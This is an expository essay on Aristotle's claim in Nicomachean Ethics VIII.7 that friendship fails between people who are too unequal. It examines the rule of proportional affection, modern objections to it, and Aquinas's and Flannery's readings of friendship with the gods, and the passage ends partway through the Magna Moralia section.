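# Aristotle's claim that friendship fails between people who are too unequal

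## What Aristotle says in Nicomachean Ethics VIII.7

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7 (1158b11–1159a12), Aristotle says that two people can be friends even when one stands well above the other, as a father stands above his son. He also says that friendship fails when the gap becomes too great, and gives the distance between a human being and a god as the plainest case. The chapter is hard to follow without the earlier chapters of Book VIII, which explain what friendship is and what kinds there are.

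### What counts as friendship

The Greek word is *philia*, and "friendship" is too narrow a translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, the Greeks used *philia* for family ties and did not limit it to relationships people choose. Aristotle applies it more widely still. In the translation of Book VIII published as *Friendship or Love*, he finds this affection between parent and offspring in birds and most animals, describes it as the bond that holds states together, and notes that men call their partners in a voyage or campaign friends. He also sees an element of friendliness in a business deal where one side lets the other pay later.

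*Philia* is a broad word, so rulers and their subjects can naturally appear among the friends of VIII.7. Its breadth also makes Aristotle's claim stronger when he denies *philia* to a pair of people. He appears to be denying them something that shipmates have, whereas an English speaker who says that he and the king are not friends tells us almost nothing.

Any of these ties becomes a friendship when there is mutual goodwill that both people recognise, a definition Aristotle develops in VIII.2. People love what is good, pleasant or useful, but a man who loves wine is not its friend. Wine does not love him back, and it would be absurd for him to wish it well, except in the sense of hoping that it keeps until he can drink it. Friends must each wish the other good and know that the other does the same. Two people who have never met may think highly of one another, but Aristotle calls them well-wishers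 rather than friends, because neither knows what the other feels.

Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of friendship because people can be loved for their usefulness, their pleasantness or their good character. Friends for use value the benefits they get from each other, and sometimes do not even enjoy each other's company. Aristotle finds them mostly among elderly men and younger ones who pursue profit. Friends for pleasure, who are mostly young, like each other as one likes a witty companion. Both kinds of friendship end easily, because nothing else holds the friends together once the profit or pleasure stops. In a virtue friendship, each loves the other for his good character, and the friendship lasts as long as they remain good. Good men are also useful and pleasant to each other, so this best kind of friendship includes what the other two provide. It is rare because good men are rare,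 and it forms slowly. Aristotle cites the proverb that friends must first eat a good deal of salt together.

Aristotle is not quite clear about how much goodwill the two lesser kinds of friendship contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he at first leaves room for all three sorts of friend to wish each other well for the other's sake, but then writes as though only virtue friends do. He comes close to not calling the other two kinds friendship at all, but keeps the name, partly out of respect for the way people talk. This ambiguity matters in VIII.7, where Aristotle writes that two people "are no longer friends". The phrase alone does not settle whether he is denying them the full relationship or every relationship called friendship.

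Aristotle also holds that friends must share a life. In VIII.5 he claims that nothing is so characteristic of friendship as living together, and he counts people who approve of each other but live apart as well-wishers rather than friends. Friends who are asleep or travelling keep the disposition without exercising it, but a long absence seems to wear away the friendship too. Physical distance therefore affects friendship by degrees, somewhat as distance in standing does in VIII.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this requirement to explain why a friendship between people of very different virtue is imperfect even when it rests on good character. People who are unequal in their moral development are less able to share activities constantly.

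Up to the end of VIII.6, Aristotle discusses friendships between equals. These friends do the same things for each other and wish each other the same things, or they trade equal amounts of different goods, such as pleasure for profit. Aristotle quotes a popular rhyming saying, *philotēs isotēs* ("love is equality"), and says that both are found most fully in the friendship of good men. In VIII.7 he turns to friendships between unequal people.

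### The argument of the chapter

In the public-domain English text headed *Reciprocity within friendships*, Aristotle begins by introducing "another kind of friendship", which "involves an inequality between the parties". His examples are father and son, elder and younger, husband and wife, and ruler and ruled. This kind is usually called friendship of superiority. Aristotle assumes here, without argument, that husbands are superior.

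These friendships differ from one another, and within each one the two people love differently. A father's love for his son is not the same as the son's love for his father, because the two have different virtues, roles and reasons for loving. So neither gets the same thing from the other as he gives, and neither should ask for it. Children owe their parents what is due to those who brought them into the world, and parents owe their children something else. Aristotle thinks that when both sides give what they owe, the friendship lasts and is as it should be.

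Inequality of this sort can occur in all three kinds of friendship. In VIII.13 Aristotle explains that a better man may befriend a worse one, and that friends for pleasure or profit may also be unequal. In *Can an Aristotelian Consider Himself a Friend of God?*, Kevin Flannery therefore counts at least six types of friendship, since each of the three kinds has an equal and an unequal form.

Friendship still requires equality, however, so Aristotle has to explain how unequal friends can achieve it. His answer is that affection should be proportional to worth (*axia*, also translated as "merit" or "desert"). "The better should be more loved than he loves," and so should a friend who brings the other more profit or surpasses him in some further way. When affection follows worth, the lesser friend's extra love makes up for what he lacks, and "a kind of equality arises". *Friendship or Love* similarly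 has "a sort of equality". Aristotle seems to mean that the result resembles equality closely enough for friendship, not that father and son become equals in the ordinary sense.

He then compares equality in friendship with equality in justice, distinguishing equality in quantity from equality in proportion to merit. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a city divides thirty honours between two men, one of whom deserves twice as much as the other. Giving each man fifteen would be equal in quantity. Giving the more deserving man twenty and the other ten would be equal in proportion to merit. Aristotle holds that proportional equality is primary in justice. This fits his remarks in VIII.10, where he describes oligarchs as rulers who keep most of the good things for themselves when they ought to distribute public property and honours by merit. In friendship the order is reversed: "quantitative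 equality is primary and proportion to merit secondary."

Aristotle does not say what has to be equal in quantity. It could be the affection, the benefits, or the standing of the two people, and his claim changes considerably depending on which he means.

Aristotle gives evidence for ranking sameness of amount above proportion in friendship. The ranking "becomes clear", he writes, when there is a wide gap between two people in virtue, vice, wealth or anything else, for then they are no longer friends "and do not even expect to be so". His reasoning seems to be that if proportion came first, a wide gap would do no special harm, because people could always adjust their affection to match it. Since a wide gap does end friendship, sameness of amount must matter more. Because people so far apart do not expect to be friends, on Aristotle's account they do not feel that anyone has refused them something.

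The translations differ on whether Aristotle means friends who become unequal or people who were always unequal. *Friendship or Love* has cases where "there comes to be a great distance", which suggests that the gap has opened over time, as when one of two friends grows rich or good and the other does not. *Reciprocity within friendships* has only "if there is a great interval". Aristotle's examples are of the second kind, since humans were never the equals of the gods.

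Aristotle gives three examples of inequality too great for friendship. The gods surpass human beings most decisively in all good things. People far beneath a king do not expect to be his friends, and worthless people do not expect to be friends with the best or wisest men. A god is superior in everything, whereas a wise man may be superior only in wisdom, and the gap between a king and a poor subject need not be one of character. Aristotle supports the example of the gods by pointing to the size of their superiority, but for kings and the best or wisest men he reports only what the people below them expect.

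Aristotle says that nobody can define exactly how unequal two people can become and still remain friends. "Much can be taken away and friendship remain," but when one party stands at a great distance, "as a god is", friendship is no longer possible. The words "taken away" imply that friendship can survive many losses before the one that ends it.

The chapter closes with a puzzle that Aristotle says arises from this point. Friends wish each other the greatest goods, and being a god would be among the greatest. But if my friend became a god, he would no longer be my friend, and since friends are good things to have, I would have wished away one of my own goods. Aristotle therefore asks whether friends really wish each other the greatest goods. He answers that a friend wishes good to his friend for the friend's sake, so the friend must remain the sort of being he is. He wishes his friend the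 greatest goods that a human being can have, but "perhaps not all" of those, because each person wishes good things for himself most of all. The puzzle assumes that a human being and a god cannot be friends. Aristotle disputes other parts of the puzzle but not this assumption, which is some sign that he regarded it as settled.

### The remedy and the limit

The two halves of the chapter are hard to reconcile. In the first, Aristotle says that unequal friends can be made equal if the better party receives more love than he gives. He sets no maximum. The rule covers "all friendships implying inequality", and in VIII.8 he repeats that love in proportion to worth is how unequal people can most truly be friends, "for thus they will make themselves equal". In the second half, he says that a great enough inequality rules out friendship. If extra affection can make up for a moderate gap, why could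 a great deal of it not make up for an enormous one?

The two halves of the chapter do not flatly contradict each other. Aristotle introduces the proportional rule for ordinary inequality, while discussing fathers and sons, husbands and wives, and rulers and subjects. The rule is about how people already in such friendships should love each other. He brings in the gods later, to make a separate point about which kind of equality comes first. He does not claim in the chapter that a human being could restore the balance with a god by loving him enough, or explain why this would not work. He never connects the remedy to the limit, so interpreters have had to supply the connection.

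A second difficulty is that Aristotle's examples seem to conflict. The chapter opens with ruler and ruled as a pair of unequal friends, but about twenty lines later he uses kings as an example of people too far above others for friendship. Perhaps the difference is one of degree, since he excludes only those who are very much a king's inferiors. But in VIII.11 he describes a king's friendship towards his subjects, whom the king tends as a shepherd tends his sheep, and makes no exception for the lowest of them. His remarks about the gods are harder to reconcile. In VIII.7 they are the clearest case of beings we cannot be friends with, but in VIII.12 he likens the friendship of children for their parents to that "of men for the gods", and calls both a friendship for what is good and superior. Either he uses "friendship" in more than one sense or he contradicts himself.

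### The other ethical works

To decide which it is, interpreters turn to two other treatises that have come down under Aristotle's name. One of them, the *Eudemian Ethics*, covers much the same ground as the *Nicomachean*. Neither title is Aristotle's own; the names may come from his pupil Eudemus and his son Nicomachus, who are supposed to have edited them. Crisp's *Aristotle* holds that Aristotle wrote no books on ethics, only lectures, and that other people later made the notes into the two works. The *Nicomachean* and *Eudemian* share three books, which are Books V to VII of the first and Books IV to VI of the second. But each has its own discussion of friendship, in Books VIII and IX of the *Nicomachean* and Book VII of the *Eudemian*.

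How much weight the *Eudemian* version deserves depends partly on its date. Most scholars have thought the *Eudemian Ethics* the earlier work and the *Nicomachean Ethics* an improvement on it, which would be a reason to discount the *Eudemian* text where the two disagree. Anthony Kenny argues against doing so in the introduction to his translation of the *Eudemian Ethics* (2011). He maintains that the three books the two works share first belonged to the *Eudemian Ethics*, and that once they are restored to it, there is no good case for treating it as immature and inferior. He also dates it to Aristotle's years at the Lyceum, the school he founded in 335 BC. If Kenny is right, we cannot dismiss an awkward *Eudemian* passage as an early draft that Aristotle later improved on.

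The *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Eudemian Ethics* agree on the basic definition of friendship. In Kenny's translation, a man becomes a friend when he receives love and returns it, and both people are fully aware of this. The *Eudemian Ethics* is more explicit about how the three kinds of friendship are related. There Aristotle compares "friendship" with "medical", a word we apply to a mind, a body, an instrument or an operation. These things share no single definition, but each is called medical because of its relation to one primary case. Virtue friendship is the primary case of friendship, and the other kinds are friendships because of their relation to it. Aristotle says that denying them the name does violence to the way people see things. He therefore allows that a relationship can be a friendship in one sense and not in another, which affects what he might mean by saying that friendship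 with a god is impossible.

The authorship of the third treatise, the *Magna Moralia* or "Great Ethics", is in doubt. *Ethics* (2010), a Cambridge survey chapter, reports the usual opinion that a pupil wrote it. Kenny takes it for a student's notes on lectures resembling the *Eudemian Ethics*, and Crisp thinks it is probably later than Aristotle. The treatise directly addresses friendship with the gods. According to the passage Flannery quotes, friendship exists only where there can be an exchange of affection, a god does not return our love, and it would be strange for anyone to claim that he loved Zeus. This objection differs from the one in VIII.7, which concerns the size of the gap, because the lack of any return would rule out friendship with a god even if the gap were small.

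Interpreters have drawn two main readings of the chapter from these texts. On the stricter reading, friendship requires equality, so no friendship of any kind is possible once the gap between two parties is too great for equality to be restored. On the other, which Flannery defends from a line in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4, a friendship of superiority can exist between two parties who are not friends. On this reading, a god can care for human beings, and they can honour him, even though the distance between them rules out companionship.

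## How proportional affection makes unequal friends equal

Both readings must account for Aristotle's rule that affection in an unequal friendship should be proportional to worth. How much the rule affects them depends on how much inequality proportional affection can make up for.

### The rule as a ratio

Aristotle gives the rule in words, but it has the form of a proportion. The affection that the better friend receives stands to the affection he gives as his worth stands to the other's:

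*affection he receives : affection he gives = his worth : the other's worth*

If a father's worth is twice his son's, the son should love his father twice as much as his father loves him. The rule also gives the right answer for friends of equal worth, who should love each other equally because the ratio is one to one.

Rearranging the proportion shows that the love each friend receives, divided by his worth, is the same for both. Likewise, the two men in the earlier example received equal honours relative to their desert, though one took twenty and the other ten.

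The proportion also means that the love each friend gives, multiplied by his own worth, comes to the same amount, so a little love from a very good person counts for as much as a great deal from an ordinary one. Aristotle does not put it this way, but he notices something similar about honour. In the translation of VIII.8 in *Book 8*, he observes that people who want honour from the good and the knowledgeable want it to confirm their own opinion of themselves.

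Writing the rule as a ratio is artificially precise, since nobody can measure affection, but it makes the rule definite enough to test. Aristotle comes close to this difficulty in IX.1. In H. Rackham's translation of *Nicomachean Ethics Book 9* (1934), he says that proportion equalises dissimilar friends much as it does a shoemaker and a weaver, who exchange their products according to value. Craftsmen can do this because money gives them a common measure. Lovers have no such measure, and Aristotle turns at once to their quarrels, in which one complains that his warm affection is not returned and the other that the lover promised everything and has delivered nothing.

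Translators differ on what worth means. *Book 8* translates the passage as love in proportion to "merit", and *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion* as love "proportioned to desert". Rackham's note in *Nicomachean Ethics.8.7* instead explains that the affection is proportionate to the benefits received. If worth is merit, a good man deserves his friend's love for what he is, but on Rackham's reading he deserves more of it only when he has done more for the friend. The text gives some support to both readings, because Aristotle says that the better friend should receive more love, and so should the more useful one. Worth probably varies with the kind of friendship, meaning usefulness between business partners and character between virtue friends. Rackham's note suits business partners but suits virtue friends badly, since a good man would still deserve their love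 in a year when he did them no favours.

### Why loving can close the gap

A son cannot give his father life and an upbringing in return for his own, but he can give him other things. In IX.2 Aristotle says that parents have the first claim on their children for support, and that it is nobler to support them than to preserve oneself. Children also owe their parents honour, as they do the gods, but the honour due to a father differs from that due to a mother, a great general or a philosopher. Aristotle adds that even a father's claim has limits, just as Zeus does not get all the sacrifices.

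None of this repays the father in kind, but in VIII.8 (1159a33–b2) Aristotle explains why love can make up the difference. He starts by observing that most people would rather be loved than love, which seems to point the other way. They enjoy being loved because it resembles being honoured, and this makes them fond of flatterers. But people want honour for the sake of something else, such as favours from the powerful, whereas they delight in being loved for its own sake.

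Aristotle says that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved. His evidence is that some mothers give up their children for others to raise and go on loving them without seeking love in return, content if they see the children doing well. He adds that we praise people who love their friends. Loving therefore seems to be the characteristic virtue of friends, and friendships last when the friends love in the right measure. "It is by loving more than in any other way" that unequal people can be friends, because loving gives them a kind of equality.

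Aristotle does not spell out the last step, but his argument seems to be that an inferior friend can love more even though most of the other's advantages are out of his reach. A boy cannot decide to have his father's experience, and a poor man cannot match a rich man's gifts, but either can give more love than he receives. If friendship consists mainly in loving, the lesser friend's extra love adds to the friendship itself, so it can make up for advantages of a different kind.

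Two remarks in the same chapter restrict the remedy. A flatterer, Aristotle says, is a friend in an inferior position, or pretends to be one and to love more than he is loved. He therefore copies the behaviour that the rule requires, and a superior who sees only the behaviour may not be able to tell the difference, so the extra love has to be sincere. Aristotle also says that lovers who demand as much love as they give are ridiculous if they have nothing lovable about them, though the demand is perhaps fair if the two are equally lovable. Loving more does not by itself entitle anyone to more love, and a lesser friend who follows the rule has to accept that the superior will love him less.

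### What the lesser friend gives back

Friends exchange benefits as well as affection, and in VIII.14 Aristotle applies similar reasoning to these. Unequal friends tend to quarrel because each expects to get more than the other. In the translation in *Book 8*, the better or more useful friend compares friendship to a commercial partnership, where those who put more in take more out. If he does not get more, he says, he is performing a public service. The needy friend replies that good friends help those in need, and asks what use a powerful friend is if one gets nothing from him.

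Aristotle thinks both are right, because the superior should get more honour and the inferior more gain. Honour is the reward for virtue and for benefiting others, and gain is help for a person in need. He compares this to how cities honour people who lose wealth in serving the public and pay those who would rather have money. A citizen cannot expect to get both from the common stock, since nobody will put up with the smaller share in everything.

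Kim (2023), in *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics on the sameness of friendship and justice*, brings equal and unequal friendships under one principle, by which equal friends reciprocate goods exactly and unequal friends reciprocate them proportionally. Kim argues that we need this principle to understand Aristotle's claim that friendship and justice are the same. The two concern the same relationships in the same communities, and anyone who works out what justice requires of him towards another person has also worked out what friendship requires. The account fits VIII.14 very well, since honour in return for gain is a proportional exchange of this kind. It fits VIII.8 less easily, because there love equalises the friends, and a mother who loves an absent child is not exchanging goods with anyone.

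Sometimes the lesser friend has nothing adequate to give back, even in honour. Aristotle's examples are the gods and parents, to whom nobody could return the equivalent of what he has received. In these cases Aristotle requires only that a friend do what he can, and says we think well of a man who serves the gods and his parents as well as he is able. He concludes that a son may not disown his father, because a debtor should pay and the son always owes more. A father may disown his son, because a creditor can cancel a debt, although Aristotle thinks a father would be unlikely to do so unless the son were very wicked.

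In IX.1 Aristotle extends this treatment to people who have taught us philosophy. The value of their teaching cannot be measured in money, and no honour could equal it, so we should return what we can. He says that when a friend gives something for the recipient's own sake, the return should be in proportion to the giver's intention, because intention is the measure of a friend. This standard is gentler than one based on the size of the benefit, since a poor man can recognise and respond to a friend's kindness whatever the gift cost.

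A son who can never repay his father is still his friend, provided he does what he can. An unpayable debt cannot be what ends a friendship, because father and son are Aristotle's first example of unequal friends.

### A worked example

Suppose that a teacher has a worth of 3 and his pupil a worth of 1, and that nobody can give another person more than 10 units of affection. If the teacher gives the pupil 3 units, the pupil should give the teacher 9, which is within the limit. Each then receives 3 units of affection per unit of worth, so the friendship is equal in Aristotle's sense.

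Suppose the teacher has 1,000 times the pupil's worth. If he still loves the pupil with 3 units, the pupil owes him 3,000, which is 300 times the most the pupil can feel. They can still keep the proportion of 1,000 to 1 if the pupil loves the teacher with all 10 units he has and the teacher loves the pupil with one hundredth of a unit.

| Teacher's worth to pupil's (invented) | Most the pupil can give | What the teacher should then give | What the pupil would owe if the teacher gave 3 |
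|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 9 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 3,000 |

The teacher's share is always 10 divided by the number of times his worth exceeds the pupil's. It shrinks as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero while the gap is finite. The proportion breaks down only if one party has infinite worth or the other has none. Aristotle says that the gods surpass us decisively in all good things, but not that their worth is infinite, and if the difference is finite, some ratio would express it. So the rule of proportion does not explain why friendship fails when the gap is too large.

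A limit could come from requiring a minimum amount of affection. The rule fixes only the ratio between the two affections, so a lukewarm pair can satisfy it as well as a devoted one. At 1,000 to 1 the teacher hardly loves his pupil at all, and it would be strange to call them friends just because his indifference is in the correct proportion. Suppose friends must each feel at least 1 unit of affection. With the ceiling of 10, friendship then becomes impossible once the gap is wider than 10 to 1. With a minimum of half a unit, the limit would be 20 to 1. Aristotle states no such minimum, but his definition of friendship requires goodwill on both sides, and presumably he would not accept a mere trace of it.

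Aristotle's advice in VIII.14 suggests another way to handle the large gap. The teacher could go on loving the pupil with 3 units, while the pupil gives his 10 because he can do no more. The pupil would then get 3 units of love per unit of worth and the teacher one hundredth of a unit, which is badly out of proportion. Aristotle tolerates something like this in the honours we give to parents and gods. But there he is discussing what people owe in return for benefits, and he does not say that the rule about affection can be relaxed in the same way. If it can, a superior could keep the friendship warm by giving more love than the ratio allows, but the friendship would lose the equality that the ratio was meant to provide.

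### Kristjánsson's objections

Kristjánsson (2018), in *Ten un-Aristotelian reasons for the instability of Aristotelian character friendships*, doubts that real people could follow the rule even when they are only modestly unequal. He calls it an "astounding principle". "Character friendship" is his name for virtue friendship. He tests the rule on what he calls the guru and the disciple, such as a PhD supervisor and a student, to avoid arguing about whether parents and husbands are naturally superior.

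His main complaint is that the principle goes against human psychology, and that Aristotle seems to contradict it himself in IX.7, where he reports that benefactors love the people they benefit more than those people love them. The benefactor is usually the superior party, at least in the respect that matters to the friendship. So the better friend apparently loves more than he is loved, the reverse of what Aristotle prescribes in VIII.7.

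Benefactors seem to love the people they help more than those people love them. The common explanation is that a benefactor is like a creditor, who looks after his debtor's safety because he wants his money back, while the debtor would be glad to be rid of him. Aristotle agrees that this fits human nature well enough, since most people have short memories and would rather be helped than help others. But he thinks the real reason lies deeper, because a benefactor feels affection even when he will never get anything back.

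Aristotle compares the benefactor to a craftsman, who loves his work more than the work would love him if it came to life. Poets especially dote on their poems, as parents do on their children. Aristotle argues that everyone loves existence and that we exist by being active. What we have made is in a way our own activity, so we love it as we love existing. The benefactor also has something noble to take pleasure in, while the recipient has only something useful, and the memory of a useful thing soon stops being pleasant. People also love what they have worked hard for, which Aristotle thinks is why mothers love their children more than fathers do.

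In the numbers used above, a teacher with three times his pupil's worth should give 3 units of love and receive 9. If Aristotle is right in IX.7 about how people feel, the teacher may well give 9 and receive 3. The teacher then gets 1 unit of love per unit of worth, and the pupil gets 9.

An obvious reply is that Aristotle is describing in IX.7 how people do love and prescribing in VIII.7 how they should. The wording supports this. He says that the better friend *should* receive more love, and he introduces the behaviour of benefactors as something that seems unreasonable and needs explaining. It would seem unreasonable only to someone who expected the recipient to love at least as much. Kristjánsson considers this reply and thinks it does not help much, because Aristotle tries throughout to base his ethics on what actually motivates people.

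That answer is too quick if it means that a norm fails whenever people commonly break it. Forgetfulness and greed explain part of the pattern, and a good recipient would have neither fault, but the deeper explanations in IX.7 do not depend on anyone's faults. A good man enjoys noble actions more than other people do, so a good benefactor should be especially fond of those he helps. Aristotle's argument in VIII.8 adds another difficulty. If loving is the characteristic virtue of friends, one would expect the better friend to be better at it, yet the rule says the worse friend should love more. Mothers who love without return are superiors who do the opposite of what the rule prescribes, and Aristotle uses them to show that friendship consists mainly in loving.

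One could ease the conflict by treating the love that superiors deserve as something close to honour. The father would then feel more tenderness and the son more reverence, so each would exceed the other in a different respect, as in VIII.14. But Aristotle can hardly say this without qualification, since in VIII.8 he distinguishes being loved from being honoured and ranks being loved higher. The conflict is probably real, and the rule is easiest to defend as an account of the love the lesser friend owes, whether or not he feels it.

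Kristjánsson also argues that the disciple is badly placed to love the guru as he deserves. The guru perceives virtue better, so he will notice its first signs in the disciple sooner than the disciple can appreciate the depth of the guru's. Young people, Kristjánsson adds, quoting Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, tend to think they know everything already. This problem gets worse as the gap grows. The worked example assumed that the pupil could always give up to 10 units of love. If his love depends on how much of the teacher's worth he can see, a wider gap may lower that maximum while raising the amount he owes.

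The remaining argument is weaker. Kristjánsson suggests that older people more often develop a "crush" on younger ones than the other way round, and that intellectual attraction follows the same pattern. He offers this as a hypothesis and admits that much of his psychology rests on armchair reflection and his own experience. Even if he is right, being charmed by someone's youth is not the same as loving their character.

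The disciple's motives raise a related problem, because a student who approaches a famous professor knows how much he could gain. A virtue friendship requires that he not want it solely for that reason, and if he tries to suppress the thought, he may deceive himself or the professor, who has met such students before and watches for them. Aristotle's flatterer poses the same difficulty. The lesser friend has to offer extra love, but the more he stands to gain, the less reason his superior has to believe in it.

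### Friendship without equalising

Kristjánsson accepts unequal friendship but objects to the equalising rule. Biss (2024), reviewing his later book *Friendship for Virtue*, reports that he allows character friendship between parents and children, and between people unequal in virtue or social position. He thinks the underlying purpose of character friendship is to help both friends develop their characters, and friends who are "good enough" can do that for each other. Biss doubts that this is the most natural reading of Aristotle. But if that is the purpose, a disciple who loves his guru too little can still learn from him, so Kristjánsson does not need affection to be proportional.

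Mooney and Williams (2016) go further in *Valuable Asymmetrical Friendships*, arguing that Aristotle and some of his modern followers expect too much symmetry from the best friendships. On the view they reject, the friends must be more or less alike in how virtuous they are, how far they identify with each other, and how far each remains a separate self. Mooney and Williams think this overlooks a valuable kind of friendship in which people can differ widely in these respects but still care for each other for their own sakes, as virtue friends do. In an earlier paper, *Asymmetrical Friendships*, they present it as a fourth kind beside Aristotle's three. They add that such friendships are familiar, whereas symmetrical ones are rare in an imperfect world.

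*Valuable Asymmetrical Friendships* mentions in its notes the friendship of teacher and pupil, which was a model of friendship in the ancient and medieval worlds and may be lopsided in all of these ways. A teacher is much less willing to be directed by the pupil than the pupil is by the teacher. Mooney and Williams see the same tension in Aristotle that Kristjánsson does, between equalising the friends and letting benefactors love more. They also consider someone who protects another person for that person's own sake but hides his identity, perhaps because revealing it would be dangerous. Aristotle would call this goodwill, since the protected person does not know of it, but Mooney and Williams cautiously suggest that it might be a borderline case of friendship.

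Aristotle can partly answer Mooney and Williams. He already allows one friend to be better than the other in a friendship based on character, and Flannery's count of six types includes this case, so some of what Mooney and Williams call a fourth kind may be what he calls friendship of superiority. They still disagree about whether the lesser friend has to make up the difference with greater affection. When a pupil admires his teacher more than the teacher admires him, Aristotle can say that this admiration makes them friends, while Mooney and Williams can say that they are friends because they care about each other and that the pupil's extra admiration is only to be expected.

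Many modern philosophers would instead object that Aristotle's "kind of equality" is not enough for friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them take friendship to be essentially a relationship among equals, and so deny that parents can be friends with their young children. The disagreement is partly verbal, because *philia* covers family ties that "friendship" does not. But Aristotle's position is also an intermediate one, since he thinks that friends need equality and that love can supply it where it is missing.

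If friends may be unequal without anything to make up for it, their inequality is no longer a reason to deny friendship between human beings and gods. Mooney and Williams point out that Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who follows Aristotle closely on human friendship, accepts friendship between human beings and God, where none of the usual symmetries holds. Someone who agrees with them about teachers and pupils, but with Aristotle about the gods, needs another reason why friendship with gods is impossible. Aristotle's requirement that friends share a life is one candidate. In IX.3 he considers two boyhood friends, one of whom grows into a man of the highest ability while the other keeps the mind of a boy. He says that they cannot be friends when they no longer like the same things or enjoy each other's company, and he does not advise the less able one to love more.

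## The reading on which a great gap ends friendship altogether

In VIII.7 Aristotle himself gives a reason for the failure, in passing, while comparing friendship with justice (1158b29–33). In justice, proportional equality comes first and quantitative equality second, and in friendship the order is reversed. On the strict reading, this explains the whole chapter, because friends need equality of amount first. Proportional affection can make up a shortfall between people who are already fairly close to equal, but not across a very wide gap. Past the limit there is no friendship of any kind, whether for character, pleasure or use.

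### The ranking and its evidence

Aristotle describes two tasks of justice in Book V. One is distribution according to worth. The other is a judge's correction of a wrong, where worth does not matter. A good man who cheats a bad one must give back exactly what a bad man would, because the judge considers only the size of the gain and the loss. Since Aristotle ranks proportion first in justice, he is presumably thinking mainly of distribution here.

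It is less clear what Aristotle is ranking in friendship, and the translations differ. *Book 8* has "quantitative equality is primary", which could mean that it matters more or that friends need it earlier. In *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion*, the word "equal" has a primary and a secondary sense, and in friendship the primary sense is "equal in quantity". If Aristotle is only distinguishing senses of a word, a father and son who love each other in proportion are still equal in the secondary sense, and it doesn't follow that proportion ever stops being enough. The strict reading needs the stronger claim that people must be equal in quantity to some degree before proportion can help make them friends.

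Aristotle's evidence is that a wide gap ends friendship. If proportion were enough for friendship, a wide gap would do it no special harm, just as it does none to distribution. If one man deserves a thousand times as much as another, the city gives him a thousand times as much and has treated both of them justly. So friendship must need something that distribution does not, and a widening gap must take it away. Sameness of amount is the obvious candidate, since the wider the gap, the less alike the amounts are.

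This is good evidence that proportion is not enough for friendship. It is weaker evidence that the friendship ends for lack of sameness of amount, because a wide gap also takes away common tastes and the chance to spend time together, and losing these might be what ends it. Aristotle also cannot mean that friends need complete sameness, since a father and his son do not have it.

The strict reading has better support on how much friendship the gap destroys. Aristotle mentions gaps in virtue, vice, wealth "or anything else", and a difference in wealth matters mostly to friends for use, so he does not seem to be thinking of virtue friendship alone. His last remark on the gods in *Book 8* is also that "the possibility of friendship ceases", which goes further than saying that the two are not friends. This second point is a little fragile because the Greek is compressed. Aristotle says only that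 when much is taken away it still remains, and that when one party is far removed, as a god is, it no longer does. The translators supply the noun, though "friendship" is the natural choice.

### Aquinas on where friendship starts

St. Thomas Aquinas, in *Book VIII Friendship*, his commentary on this part of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, explains why proportion and equality should come in a different order in friendship than in justice. In justice, we first use proportion to judge what each thing or person is worth, and then make the exchange equal. Berquist, in *Unequal Friendships and the Nature of Loving*, a modern lecture in the same tradition, gives the example of a house sale, in which the parties first settle the market value and the buyer then pays it. In friendship, there must first be some equality between the two people, and only then does each give the other what suits his excellence.

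According to St. Thomas, a great gap ends friendship because friendship is a kind of union, and people who are far apart cannot form one. He calls equality "the goal of justice and the starting point of friendship," since justice makes unequal things equal, while friendship makes use of an equality that already exists.

This fits a remark in VIII.1 that friends have no need of justice, whereas just people still need friendship. In his comment on it, St. Thomas says that friends would have all things in common, and that a friend is another self, towards whom there can be no question of justice. The reading also makes sense of why friendship would tolerate less inequality than justice does, which looks odd beside Kim's account, on which the two make the same demands. Two people could owe each other the same things as friends and as fellow citizens, and still need to be much closer together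 to be friends at all.

A father and son do not start out equal, so St. Thomas cannot mean that friends must be exactly equal beforehand. He says that they "must approach equality", and on VIII.8 he adds that the lesser friend's abundance of love makes up for what his condition lacks. On this account, people must first be near enough to equal, and extra love then makes up the remaining difference. This answers the question that the rule of proportion left open. In the earlier example, a teacher with a thousand times his pupil's worth could keep his affection in the right ratio to the pupil's, but the two would be too unequal for the ratio to matter.

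It is hard to say what counts as being near enough. A newborn child is about as far below its father in strength and understanding as one human being can be below another, yet Aristotle counts the father's affection for it as friendship by nature. St. Thomas suggests one kind of nearness in his comments on VIII.1, where he says that all human beings have a natural friendship for one another because they belong to the same species. We see it, he says, when someone stops a stranger from taking the wrong road. If nearness meant belonging to the same species, the child would be near its father and the gods would be far from both. But every human being would also be near every other, and Aristotle says that worthless people are too far from the best and wisest to expect their friendship.

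St. Thomas says the gods are so far above us that they have no friendship with human beings "so as to converse and live with them". He takes Aristotle's gods to be separated substances, beings that exist apart from matter, which Aristotle calls gods in the pagan manner. On kings he stays closer to Aristotle but adds a moral judgment. In VIII.7 people far below a king merely do not expect his friendship, whereas in St. Thomas's Latin they do not think themselves worthy of it.

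He also limits his claim, saying that "the friendship we are discussing" does not survive when people are as far apart as human beings are from God. That leaves room for another kind of friendship that could survive. So although he explains the ranking as the strict reading requires, he does not clearly conclude that a great gap ends friendship altogether.

Flannery points to another work in which Aquinas faced the question directly, while discussing charity, the love that joins human beings to God. The objection there is that friendship requires equality and God is infinitely distant from us, so we cannot be friends with God. Flannery observes that Aquinas could have replied by citing the friendships in Book VIII that do not require strict equality. Instead he answered that human beings have charity only insofar as grace makes them sharers in the divine nature and children of God. He apparently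 accepted that equality was necessary, and held that God raises people to it. The objection goes further than Aristotle, however, who speaks in VIII.7 of a great distance, not an infinite one.

### A god who does not return our love

The *Magna Moralia* reaches the same conclusion about the gods, but for a different reason, which is that a god does not return our love (II.11, 1208b26–31). In the lines Flannery quotes, it says that people are wrong to think there is friendship towards gods and towards lifeless things. It adds that we do not love a god either, since it would be strange to say one loved Zeus.

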